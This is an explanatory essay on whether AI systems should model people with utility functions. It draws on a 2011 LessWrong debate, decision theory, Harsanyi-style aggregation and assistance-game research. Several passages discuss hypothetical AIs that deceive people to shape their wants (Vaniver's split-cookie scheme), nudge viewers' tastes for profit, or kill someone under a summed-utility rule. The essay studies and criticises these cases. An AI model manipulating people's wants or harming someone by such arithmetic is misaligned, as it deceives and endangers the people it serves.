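# Satisfying wants or shaping them: whether an AI should model people as having utility functions

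## The question and the exchange it comes from

Anyone who builds an AI system to help people has to give it some account of what people want. The most common account, from economics and decision theory, treats each person as having a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. The system's job is then to bring about outcomes with high numbers. A rival account denies that people have any such fixed ranking. It holds that wants arise in response to circumstances, so an AI that controls the circumstances also helps shape the wants. Such an AI could also change what people want to fit the world as it is.

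Both views appeared in a short and rather testy exchange in 2011 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Neither participant argued the case at length, but one of them named the rival view "want curation" and gave an example simple enough to analyze.

### The exchange

The two met in the comments under *Secrets of the eliminati*, a post that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published in July 2011. It belongs to a series on psychology that opens with *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, about a machine that shoots at anything blue although nothing in its program amounts to a goal. In the later post, Alexander asked whether people are like that too, and leaned toward yes. On his view, people have different tendencies in different situations, and an observer later calls the pattern a "preference". Someone who eats dinner at six every day can say "I prefer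 to eat at six", but on this view the preference did not cause any of the dinners.

A reader objected that this was fine for prediction but didn't help with the question "What utility function should we give the FAI?" FAI stood for Friendly AI, then the name for an advanced AI that would reliably benefit people. Alexander replied that one common plan for a Friendly AI was to find out human preferences and act on them, so it would be important to know if people had no coherent preferences.

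A commenter, TimFreeman, thought this overstated the difficulty. Freeman granted that preferences are an imperfect abstraction, but said the same is true of "my left hand." Blood flows in and out of it, skin flakes off it, and nobody can say exactly where it stops, yet people still talk sensibly about their left hands. Another commenter, Vaniver, answered that an AI told to do what a person wants would have to ask "which you?", since the part that enjoys eating conflicts with the part that wants to look good. Freeman saw no need for the AI to settle that, because it could invent a drug that lets the person eat freely and stay thin, explain the consequences, and offer it.

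They then discussed whether an AI could add up the utilities of different people ("They are numbers. Add them," Freeman wrote). Freeman's most general claim there was that an AI cannot act on people's wants unless it represents people as having wants. The only way Freeman could see to do that was to give each person a utility function. Freeman was open to a better idea, but not to dropping the problem because it was hard.

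As an alternative, Vaniver asked, "What if wants did not exist a priori, but only in response to stimuli?" Suppose the AI has one cookie and asks two people, Alice and Bob, how to divide it. Alice does not care about cookies as such; she cares about getting her way. She decides that the cookie is hers and will throw the biggest tantrum she can if the AI rules otherwise, while Bob only grumbles to himself. Now suppose the AI instead goes to each of them separately, says it is going to make a cookie just for them, and asks what they would like in it. Both enjoy the sugar, the choosing and feeling special, and neither realises that they are eating half of the dough. Vaniver stipulated that Alice is equally happy either way, because she gets her way in both cases, and that Bob is happier with the personal cookie because he gets more to eat. So the AI would never ask them to agree on a split,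 since Alice would turn it into a contest.

Vaniver concluded from this that a Friendly AI would engage in "want curation rather than want satisfaction", and cited the old advice to try to want what you have. Want satisfaction means taking people's wants as given and changing the world to fit them. Want curation means choosing what people encounter so that they develop wants that are easier or better to fulfil. Vaniver also thought such an AI would find a model of how people respond to stimuli more useful than a model of their utilities.

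Freeman never took up the proposal. Freeman edited their last long comment to end the conversation, complaining that Vaniver changed the topic with every turn. The complaint is partly fair here, because Freeman had made a claim about how an AI must describe people, and much of Vaniver's answer was about what an AI should do to them.

### What a utility function is

In decision theory, a person prefers A to B if they would rather have A. Enough of these comparisons make a ranking, and anyone can put numbers on a ranking. The numbers in a utility function must also rank gambles, because most real choices have uncertain outcomes. A gamble's rating is the average of the numbers for its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the person prefers the gamble with the higher average.

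In the thread under *Secrets of the eliminati*, a commenter uses an example to correct the idea that only the ranking of outcomes matters. Two people, here called Ana and Carl, both value receiving $1,000 at 1 and receiving $100,000 at 3. Ana values receiving $10,000 at 1.9 and Carl values it at 2.1, so both rank the three sums in the same order. If they are offered a choice between a certain $10,000 and a coin flip between $1,000 and $100,000, the flip is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 to each of them. Ana takes the flip because 2 is more than 1.9, and Carl takes the certain $10,000 because 2 is less than 2.1.

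Why should anybody's choices fit numbers like these? The standard answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It assumes four things about a person's choices among gambles:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
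- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so wonderful or so terrible that the smallest chance of it swamps everything else.
- Independence: mixing the same third thing into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee, if the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases.

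If a person's choices meet all four conditions, there is a utility function whose averages reproduce every choice the person makes. The function is inferred from the choices. The theorem doesn't show that real people meet the conditions, or that the numbers exist in their heads and cause their choices. Alexander's remarks about dinner at six are therefore consistent with the theorem.

The theorem also leaves the zero and the unit of the scale open, much as a thermometer can read in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If a function *u* represents someone's choices, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Subtracting 1 from each of Ana's numbers and halving the result gives 0, 0.45 and 1 for the three sums. This changes none of her choices and makes the scale easier to read. The 0.45 now means that Ana would be indifferent between a certain $10,000 and a gamble that pays $100,000 with a probability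 of 0.45 and $1,000 otherwise. For Carl, that probability is 0.55.

This freedom causes trouble when we add two people's utilities together. Multiplying all of Alice's numbers by ten changes none of her choices, but it gives her much more weight in the sum of her utility and Bob's. Johannes Treutlein wrote in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that just summing utility functions is underspecified until somebody also picks a scaling. The instruction "They are numbers. Add them" was therefore incomplete, though Freeman did have a scaling in mind, which put everybody on a scale from 0 to 1.

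Researchers who train learning systems mostly work with a reward function, which is closely related to a utility function. It gives a score at each step, like the points in a video game, and training pushes the system toward behaviour that earns a high total. An observer can also attribute a reward function to a person. If someone keeps walking around puddles, the observer may suppose that every wet step loses them a few points.

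### Reading wants off behaviour

Vaniver asked Freeman how anyone would measure a person's utility, and suggested looking at what the person does. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference. Alexander warns about this method in his post. Enthusiasts for cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of later revival, sometimes argue that someone who would run from a burning building strongly dislikes death, so failing to sign up for cryonics goes against that person's own revealed preferences. But not signing up is also a choice, and one could just as well infer from it that the person does not much mind dying, which would make running from the fire the inconsistent choice.

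Both inferences assume that a person has a single utility function that assigns one value to death. Alexander preferred what amounts to a stimulus-response model, which predicts what a person does or feels from the situation, without assuming a stable goal. In this model, fire prompts people to run, but the thought of dying of old age doesn't prompt them to buy a cryonics policy.

This is weaker evidence against utility functions than it seems, because a single function, with a single value for a longer life, can produce both behaviours. A commenter worked through both decisions as expected-utility calculations. Running from the fire is almost certain to prolong life and takes little effort. Cryonics costs a good deal of money for what even its keenest supporters would rate as a smaller chance of a longer life.

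Vaniver made a more general point in the same direction. Given a complete record of what someone does in every situation, one can always construct a utility function that reproduces those decisions, provided the function may take the situation itself as an input. But such a function only restates the record, so it predicts nothing about situations the record leaves out. The real disagreement is about what stays constant. Someone who uses a utility model assumes that a person's ranking of outcomes carries over from one situation to the next, while someone who uses a stimulus-response model assumes that the person's responses are more dependable. Which assumption works better is an empirical question. One commenter, who found that imagining other people as having preferences mostly worked, was willing to drop the habit for any model that reliably predicted better, but not for an argument.

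The cookie story fits either model, so it does not settle the matter. Vaniver began by saying that Alice cares about getting her way, which is a stable goal. If "Alice gets her way" is given a high number, the personal cookie satisfies her efficiently, with half the dough. What counts as her way changes with the situation. She wants the whole cookie when Bob is a rival for it, and the choice of raisins or chocolate when he is out of sight. But under either model, the AI chose its question so that Alice would never demand the whole cookie.

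### Two questions in one

How an AI should model people is therefore a separate question from what it should do about their wants. Freeman paired utility functions with satisfying wants, and Vaniver paired stimulus-response models with shaping them, but either model can be used for either purpose.

| | The AI satisfies wants | The AI shapes wants |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility model** | A travel assistant estimates how a client weighs price against journey time, and books the flight that scores best. | A streaming service estimates each viewer's tastes as a set of numbers, and recommends whatever will move those tastes toward shows that are cheap to make. |
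| **Stimulus-response model** | A nursery robot learns which cries follow a missed feed and which follow a wet nappy, and brings milk or a clean nappy. | Vaniver's AI offers Alice and Bob a personal cookie each, so that neither wants the other's share. |

A streaming service can model its viewers as having utility functions and still shape their tastes. Its designers only have to allow that a viewer's utilities may change by next month, and plan on that change. A model of the viewer lets them predict how the viewer will react, but to choose an action they also need an objective. Somebody has to decide whether that objective scores the results by the tastes viewers had at the start, the tastes they end up with, or something else, such as the service's costs, because the viewer's current utility function doesn't determine which to use.

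Shaping wants need not go against the person, either. *Wanting to Want*, another LessWrong post, describes Mimi, a heroin addict who wants heroin but also wants not to want it, and who may go through rehab to lose the desire. An AI could ascribe to Mimi a utility function that ranks a life without the craving above a life with the craving and a steady supply of heroin, and then help her lose the craving. It would be satisfying one of her wants by removing another. A reader of that post suspected that most such cases are really internal conflicts, in which one part of a person wishes the other parts away. If so, Vaniver's question "which you?" applies again, and the AI has to choose which part to side with before it can satisfy the person's wants.

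Satisfying a young child's wants without assuming a utility function looks easy, but satisfying an adult's looks harder. An AI that simply met each of Mimi's responses as it came would supply her with heroin in the morning and book her into a clinic in the afternoon. Alexander's companion post, *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, suggests that the nearest thing to a preference is a tendency in reflective equilibrium, roughly one that a person still endorses after trying to make their various tendencies fit together. This helps because an AI could take those endorsed tendencies as its instructions while its designers still believed that nobody has a utility function.

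Vaniver's step from the model to the policy still seems partly right. If wants arise only in response to what people encounter, there may be no neutral way to offer a cookie. Asking Alice how to divide it brings out different wants than asking her about ingredients, and an AI that resolves to leave her wants alone must still say something. But an effect the AI can't avoid is different from one it intends. It could ask Alice and Bob whatever question they would have faced without it, ask them beforehand how they would like to settle such things, or tell them both how much dough there is. A good stimulus-response model would predict what Alice does in each case, including any tantrum, but it wouldn't determine which option the AI should choose.

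## The argument that helping people means giving them utility functions

Freeman's claim that an AI can act on people's wants only by giving each person a utility function skips several steps. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The AI is supposed to do what people want.
2. To do that, it has to represent each person as wanting some things more than others.
3. It usually has several options, so it has to rank their outcomes from each person's point of view.
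4. It can rarely be sure what an option will lead to, so it has to weigh risks on each person's behalf.
5. Many options help one person at another's expense, so it has to trade off gains against losses.
6. The only representation that does all this is a utility function for each person, on a scale that everyone shares.

Even an AI that only takes orders needs some idea of what people want. In 2007, Wei Dai asked on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, how an AI told "please get an apple for me" would know whether to buy the apple or pick it. Freeman (2007) replied in *UCaRtMaAI paper* that the AI would look for the simplest explanation of the person's goals, given how people had behaved.

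Ranking outcomes doesn't require numbers. Suppose an AI books lunch for Omar, who likes fish best, then soup, then salad. If it can get him any of the three, that order is enough. But if it has to choose between a café that certainly has soup and a restaurant that has fish on 60% of days and otherwise only salad, the order isn't enough, as with Ana and Carl. In the terms of the textbook chapter *9.1 Preferences and Utility*, the AI needs the probability of fish at which Omar's preference flips from the soup to the gamble. If it flips at 70%, soup is seven tenths of the way from salad to fish in utility, and the AI should book the café.

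Then Dina joins him. She would give up the soup for any chance of fish above 20%, so soup is at 0.2 for her. With salad at 0 and fish at 1 for both of them, the restaurant is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the café 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so they should go to the restaurant. But if lunch matters ten times as much to Omar as to Dina, and the AI multiplies his numbers by ten, the café wins by 7.2 to 6.6. The lunches each of them would choose don't reveal that factor of ten. So the AI needs numbers with a common unit to trade one person's wants off against another's, though it doesn't need them to weigh one person's risks.

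Rankings alone are a poor guide to such trade-offs. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) borrows an example about five kindergarten children. Four prefer plan X to plan Y because X gives them 1,001 toys each and Y gives them 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only Y would cure. An AI that knew only the rankings would see that four children prefer X and one prefers Y. More generally, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can combine everybody's rankings into one consistent social ranking if it must also follow unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and ignore what people think of options that aren't under consideration. Peitler and Schlag note that giving each person a utility function for gambles doesn't by itself remove the impossibility.

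The argument is weaker where it assumes that the AI must do all the ranking and weighing itself. With Freeman's diet drug, the AI leaves the choice to the person and only has to guess that they might like to have the drug. Vaniver objected that an extra option can leave someone worse off. A person who turns down an offer of artificial bliss on philosophical grounds might struggle with temptation and wish the AI had never mentioned it. An AI with limited time also still has to decide whose drug to develop first. Offering choices probably reduces how often an AI must weigh outcomes for people, but it doesn't eliminate the need.

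### Ascription as a stance

Alexander doubted that people have utility functions in their heads. Freeman used the comparison with "my left hand" to argue that this doesn't matter, since a concept can be useful even if the thing it refers to has no exact boundaries. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, had made a more careful case for wants and beliefs in general. In what he calls the intentional stance, an observer decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

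In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the phone and learns that the caller is coming home early with the boss and will pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears this can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle of wine in it. A Martian who predicted everything from physics could get the same answer, but only by tracking every near-collision on the way, and would find the eavesdropper's success miraculous. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

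Describing people as having wants can therefore capture a real pattern in their behaviour even if nothing in the brain is structured that way. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for people who work on AI safety, stresses this distinction. So Alexander could be right about the brain, and Freeman could still be justified in talking about preferences.

That is a good defence of ascribing wants, but wanting one thing more than another is much less precise than 0.8 and 0.9. Dennett admits that the stance is bad at predicting fine detail. It may well predict that a politician will side with the unions against the party, but it won't predict the exact words of the speech. He also tells a joke in which a customer asks for some baked beans and is asked, "How many?" His point is that people often have to make a wish more exact than it was in order to put it into words, and that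 they then acquire an interest in getting exactly what they said. Something similar could happen to Omar when the AI asks at what chance of fish he would give up the soup. He can name a figure, and he may stick to it, even if he had none in mind before.

The stance also fails in some of the cases where help is hardest. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe and want, and he allows that two rival interpretations of someone could be about equally good. This hardly matters for prediction, but it can change how an AI should help. For example, one observer of a dieter who always eats half the cake and throws the rest away might see someone who wants to be thin and has weak moments, while another sees someone who loves cake and feels guilty about it. Both predict that the dieter will throw away half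 of the next cake, but they would disagree about whether an AI should hide that cake or bake it.

Freeman also appealed to the Church-Turing thesis, the idea that a computer can carry out any definite procedure. People reason usefully about one another's preferences, Freeman argued, so an AI must be able to do it too. This seems right, but people mostly do it without numbers. The argument therefore supports giving an AI the everyday concept of a preference and leaves open whether it needs a utility function.

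### A utility function for anything

A much quicker argument gives a utility function to anything that acts, which would make all of this unnecessary. The LessWrong post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* granted that someone could in principle capture a person's preferences in an enormously complex utility function, but argued that other models describe people better. In the comments, timtyler replied that any computable model of an agent converts easily into a utility model. At each moment, the action that the agent will actually take gets a utility of 1 and every other action gets 0. If the agent then takes the action with the highest utility, it maximises a utility function while behaving exactly as before.

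Another commenter objected that utilities belong to outcomes, not decisions. Timtyler answered that an agent controls only its actions, and that physics and the rest of the world turn those actions into outcomes.

The construction is mathematically valid, but it predicts no more than Vaniver's function built from a complete record of someone's choices, since it assigns a 1 only to the action the agent is already known to take. Ones and zeros assigned to yesterday's actions imply nothing about today's. Dennett discussed a very similar trick, in which someone calls a lectern a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but everyone already knew it would, and the beliefs and desires were chosen afterwards to fit. Ana's 0.45, however, can be used to predict her other choices. If her preferences meet the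 standard conditions, she will also prefer a 50% or 60% chance of the $100,000 to the certain $10,000, and an observer can check whether she does.

The function is no better as a guide to helping. Suppose Bob hands his wallet to a mugger. The function assigns this a 1 because it is what he does. If the AI had scared the mugger off, Bob would have walked home with his wallet, and the function would have assigned that a 1 too. By this measure, nobody's life can go better or worse, so the AI could do nothing to raise Bob's utility.

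A function that could guide an AI has to score outcomes, including ones the person could never bring about alone. Simple models of that kind have some success. A commenter on the same post pointed to microeconomics, which predicts that people buy less of something when its price rises and that caps on rents lead to shortages. Another commenter called the point about prices trivial. Both predictions are about large groups of buyers and sellers, and they would fit many different utility functions for Bob.

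### Alice, Bob and a scale from 0 to 1

In *Secrets of the eliminati*, Vaniver had asked what an AI should do about people who care about everything more than others do and explode when they don't get their way. Freeman proposed trading people off against each other by giving everyone the same utility range, where 0 means that the person and all their friends and relatives get tortured to death, and 1 means that the person gets everything they want. Anyone who cares more about one thing then has to care less about something else.

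To show how this works, Freeman made up numbers for Alice, who is obsessed with a cookie, and Bob, who doesn't like Alice. One cookie raises either person's utility all the way to 1.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Torture for everybody | 0 | 0 |
| No cookie, Alice dead | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| No cookie, Alice alive | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Alice gets the cookie | 1 | 0.8 |
| Bob gets the cookie | 0.1 | 1 |

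If the AI has a cookie, giving it to Alice yields 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and giving it to Bob yields 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the AI gives it to Alice. If there is no cookie, letting Alice live yields 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and killing her yields 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95, so the AI kills her.

The AI would also gamble with Alice's life. Suppose it can flip a fair coin that either kills Alice or gets her a cookie, and that Bob's utility is the same in both cases. The flip is worth 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.525 to Alice, and living on without a cookie is worth 0.1, so the AI flips the coin. It would still take the gamble at much worse odds, as long as the chance of a cookie was above about 5.3%.

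Freeman blamed the killing on Alice's obsession, which took up so much of her range that little was left for her wish to live. Earlier in the thread, Freeman had called it "a fine outcome" when someone with one outsized desire loses out on something else, but it is hard to agree when Alice loses her life.

The result depends on the choice of scale. If the AI multiplies all of Alice's numbers by three, letting her live yields 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 and killing her yields 0.15 + 0.9 = 1.05. Bob's idea of "everything" matters too. Suppose he hears of something so wonderful that a cookie now gets him only halfway to the top. His other numbers halve as well, so his gain from Alice's death falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the two options tie at 0.5. If he can imagine anything better still, letting Alice live scores higher. On this scale, an AI that gave Bob grander ambitions would also reduce the weight given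 to his other wants.

Freeman pointed out that the gamble is a separate problem because it involves only one person's utilities. Rescaling those utilities doesn't change it. If the numbers are right, Alice would choose the coin flip, and the AI is doing what she wants. Most people would suspect that the numbers are wrong. Perhaps Alice threw a big tantrum over the cookie, and the AI took it at face value.

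### Compassion and respect

Freeman's earlier proposal, "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence" (2007), would have been better for Alice. The AI would estimate each person's utility as a whole number in a fixed range, say from 0 to 1,023, and take a weighted average. Wei Dai objected that a person's behaviour doesn't fix the scale of their utilities. Freeman replied that the fixed range rules out many rescalings, because the numbers would overflow. But it still allows some, since a person whose utilities run from 0 to 500 could just as well have utilities that run from 0 to 1,000.

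The proposal also treated gains and losses differently. In *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, Freeman (2007) explained that the AI multiplies each person's gain by a compassion coefficient and each person's loss by a respect coefficient. If the two coefficients are equal, the AI behaves like Robin Hood, taking money or even internal organs from one person whenever somebody else needs them slightly more. Freeman expected people who were doing well to want to get rid of such an AI. If respect is far greater than compassion, the AI does almost nothing, because nearly every action harms somebody a little. Freeman's example was breathing, which uses up oxygen others could have used.

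Freeman wanted respect to be as large as possible while still having the AI try to prevent most violent crime, and guessed that a ratio of about 10 would work. Stopping a robbery helps the victim and thwarts the robber, so with a ratio of 10 the AI steps in only if the victim stands to lose more than ten times what the robber stands to gain. To find the right ratio, Freeman suggested showing the AI videos of violent crimes and comparing its estimates of what the victims stood to lose and the attackers stood to gain.

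In the case without a cookie, killing Alice gives Bob 0.1 and takes 0.05 from Alice. With a ratio of 10, her loss counts as 0.5, so the AI leaves her alone, as it would with any ratio above 2. But it would still choose the coin flip, because a 50% chance of gaining 0.9 is worth 0.45, while a 50% chance of losing 0.05 counts as only 0.25 after multiplying by 10.

The blogger Peter (2007), in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, complained that Freeman was adjusting parameters to get results that fit current intuitions, and argued that a more general method would do better in conditions nobody had imagined yet. The ratio of 10 does look open to that criticism. Still, many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help someone else by the same amount, and a plain sum counts the two equally.

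By 2011 Freeman was relying on a plain sum of people's utilities, and hoped this would keep the AI out of contests over status. If people hate losing status, then moving Alice down and Bob up lowers Alice's utility more than it raises Bob's, so the AI leaves things alone. This depends on how much people hate losing status, and it didn't help Alice in the cookie example.

### Adding one person's utility to another's

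Vaniver thought the sum made no sense, because the numbers in a utility function have meaning only relative to one another, and adding the numbers from two functions destroys what made each function useful. Another commenter said that the air pressure in a room and the price of silver are also numbers, but nobody can add them without a conversion factor. Freeman answered that the scale from 0 to 1 was a conversion factor, and that critics should say what was wrong with it. This was a fair reply, because utilities can be added once someone has fixed a scale, but the choice of that scale still needs a reason.

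Economists have long disagreed about whether utilities can be compared between people. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts Arrow's view that such comparisons have no meaning with that of the economist John Harsanyi, who thought utilities could be compared and added up. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports adding them. Applied to an AI, the theorem assumes that the AI's judgements about society meet the same conditions as each person's preferences about gambles. It also assumes that the AI is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, and prefers one option to another if somebody prefers it and nobody objects.

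The reasoning goes like this. Because the AI must be indifferent whenever everyone is, its score for an outcome can depend only on how much utility each person gets. Its score for a gamble is the average of its scores for the possible outcomes, and each person's utility for the gamble is an average in the same way. A score that respects those averages has to rise in fixed proportion to each person's utility. So, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice, the AI's score W for *n* people must have the form

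W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is the positive weight that the AI gives it, and so on. The result does not depend on perfect agreement with its assumptions: *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that it holds approximately when they are nearly true.

One can still reject the assumptions. Suppose two patients need the last dose of a drug, and the weighted sum of utilities is the same whoever gets it. By that measure, tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to whoever is nearest the door. Someone who thinks the coin toss is fairer, and therefore better, has to deny that society's preferences about gambles work like an individual's.

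Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets, which is a bigger gap for Freeman's purposes. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that a version of the theorem can't guarantee equal weights without giving the scales of the utilities a meaning of their own. On Freeman's numbers, the AI kills Alice if both weights are 1 and spares her if her weight is 3, and Harsanyi's theorem permits either set of weights.

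One way to fill the gap is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. This is called range normalisation, and the policy of adding up the results is called relative utilitarianism. Peitler and Schlag derive relative utilitarianism by adding a requirement to treat people anonymously and then relaxing one of Arrow's restrictions. They get two versions, depending on which restriction they relax: one takes the worst and best outcomes from the current menu, and the other takes them from everything possible in the setting.

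The choice of range changes which plan wins in the kindergarten case. If plans X and Y are the only outcomes that count, each child has one plan at 1 and the other at 0, so X wins by 4 to 1 and the fifth child dies. If the range includes each child's own death, losing one toy out of 1,001 barely lowers a child's score, so Y scores almost 5 and X scores 4. Freeman's scale, with torture at the bottom, also has this wider range. An AI using it would save the fifth child but kill Alice. Scaling to the available options is hardly better for her. If the only options are "kill" and "spare", her life and Bob's irritation count equally, and the AI is indifferent.

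Another method, variance normalisation, rescales each person's utilities to have the same spread around their average, so that a single extreme outcome has less influence. Over the five outcomes in the table, counted equally, the standard deviations are 0.377 for Alice and 0.358 for Bob. After rescaling, Bob's gain from Alice's death is still about twice her loss. But if the AI leaves out the outcome in which everybody is tortured, Bob's standard deviation shrinks to 0.083 while Alice's stays near 0.4, and his gain becomes more than nine times her loss. Range normalisation gives almost the same ratios, 2 with that outcome and 9.5 without it. At least for Alice and Bob, the ratio depends much more on which outcomes the AI includes than on which method it uses.

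A third option is to multiply people's gains instead of adding them. *Quantifying Inefficiency* describes an older proposal that measures those gains from a state that is among the worst for everybody, such as the death of all members of society. Tripling Alice's gains then triples the score of every option, so it can't change which one scores highest. With torture for everybody as the starting point, sparing Alice scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and killing her scores 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. Multiplying therefore favors sparing her, while adding the same made-up numbers favored killing her.

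In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) call people's utilities comparable if they share a unit. Adding *t* of this unit always raises each person's utility by *t*. The unit may be an ordinary good or something more abstract. They show that Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the multiplying rule all add up utilities in a common unit, and differ only in which unit they use. People's preferences may allow several units, and choosing between them then takes further economic or moral reasons. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that any of the units measures how happy people are.

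Money is an obvious candidate for the unit, but the choice of unit can affect whom an AI helps first. If a rich man would pay £50 for a cookie and a poor woman can pay only £10 for her dinner, an AI that counts in pounds will get him the cookie before it gets her the dinner.

Freeman believed that ordinary judgement could settle how to compare different people's wants. Nearly everyone agrees that one person's want to stay alive tomorrow is greater than another's want to eat dinner tomorrow, so Freeman concluded that there must be some procedure for comparing them. Such judgements do rule out some scales. Anyone who thinks that Alice's life outweighs Bob's irritation has already rejected a plain sum of Freeman's numbers. But many scales fit the easy cases and give different answers in close ones, and people who agree about life and dinner may still disagree about whether Omar's lunch matters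 ten times as much as Dina's. If Arrow was right, no fact settles their disagreement, and whoever builds the AI has to decide how much each person's wants should count.

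## Learning what people want from what they do

Freeman made up the numbers for Alice and Bob, but an AI that helps real people would have to find out their utilities. Hardly anyone can state their own, so researchers mostly try to infer them from behaviour. The main method is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system on a reward function, while the inverse method infers a reward function that would explain somebody's behaviour.

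*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that inferring rewards from behaviour also requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's actions depend on their rewards. If an AI assumes that people always do what is best for them, it can infer that the person who keeps walking around puddles dislikes stepping in them. If it assumes that people wander at random, it can't infer anything. Even with the right assumption, several reward functions usually fit the behaviour, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. This person may care about keeping their feet dry or about protecting new shoes. A robot could copy the walk without knowing which, but an AI that buys boots for the person needs to know the right reason.

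### Noisy choice

People make mistakes, so researchers usually assume that they choose better options more often without always choosing the best. The most common version of this assumption is Boltzmann rationality. For a choice between two options *a* and *b*, the probability of choosing *a* is

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / (e^(βQ(a)) + e^(βQ(b)))

Here Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after choosing *a*, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost never make a mistake.

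Suppose Omar's canteen offers soup and salad every day, and he takes soup on 80 days out of 100 and salad on the other 20. He is four times as likely to take soup as salad, so e^(β × gap) = 4, where the gap is Q(soup) − Q(salad), and β × gap is about 1.39. An AI would infer that soup is worth 1.39 more to him than salad if it assumed β = 1, but only 0.69 more if it assumed β = 2.

The AI can't tell from Omar's lunches whether he has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a mild one and chooses with care. This hardly matters if the AI serves only Omar, since a wrong β (how carefully it assumes he chooses) scales all the gaps between his utilities by the same factor. But if the AI also serves Dina, it may scale her gaps by a different factor, and then it is again adding up utilities without a common unit.

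Systematic mistakes cause more trouble. If a chess beginner falls for the same trap in nine games out of ten, this formula implies that she likes losing her queen. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a walker who looks at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because the other one is out of sight. An AI that assumes noisy choice concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. In these simulations, using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than the person's irrationality did when the AI modelled it correctly.

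### Assistance games

So far the AI has watched first and helped later. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues combined the two in what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an AI act in the same world and share one reward function, which depends on the state of the world, on what each of them does, and on a quantity θ that stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The AI has only a probability for each value that θ might take. Together they try to maximise the total reward they can expect,

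J = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

where R₁ is the shared reward at the first step, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because the AI's score depends on what the person wants rather than on whether they approve, fooling them doesn't pay. Finding out what they want does pay, as long as it isn't too much bother.

For example, Dina asks an AI to bring her lunch but doesn't say what. The AI starts out treating soup and salad as equally likely. Then she mentions that she is cold, which she does on 30% of the days when she wants soup and 20% of the days when she wants salad. The probability that she wants soup rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If the right lunch is worth 1 to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and being asked lowers the value by 0.1, then bringing soup at once is worth 0.6 on average and asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the AI asks. If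 it were 95% sure she wanted soup, it would bring soup without asking. And if Dina can swap a wrong lunch for the right one, and swapping lowers the value by only 0.05, then bringing soup at 60% certainty is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98, and the AI shouldn't ask.

For years researchers could solve only toy versions of these games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) handled more than 10^400 possible goals. Their game takes place in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to infer the design from what the person does. Each correct move earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong. AssistanceZero learns to predict the house and the person's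 next action, then searches ahead through possible moves, like a chess program.

Sixteen people built houses with the assistant. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed fewer actions than when they built alone. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest.

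To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how people build, and they compared eight. Two assumed that people pursue the goal more or less optimally. These finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people managed 25%, and assistants trained with these two models did worst. Models that only learned from recordings what people tend to do next predicted single actions much better, but the best of them built just 9% in three minutes. The most useful assistants came from models that combined the recordings with planning toward the goal, so the result doesn't fully support either side of the 2011 exchange.

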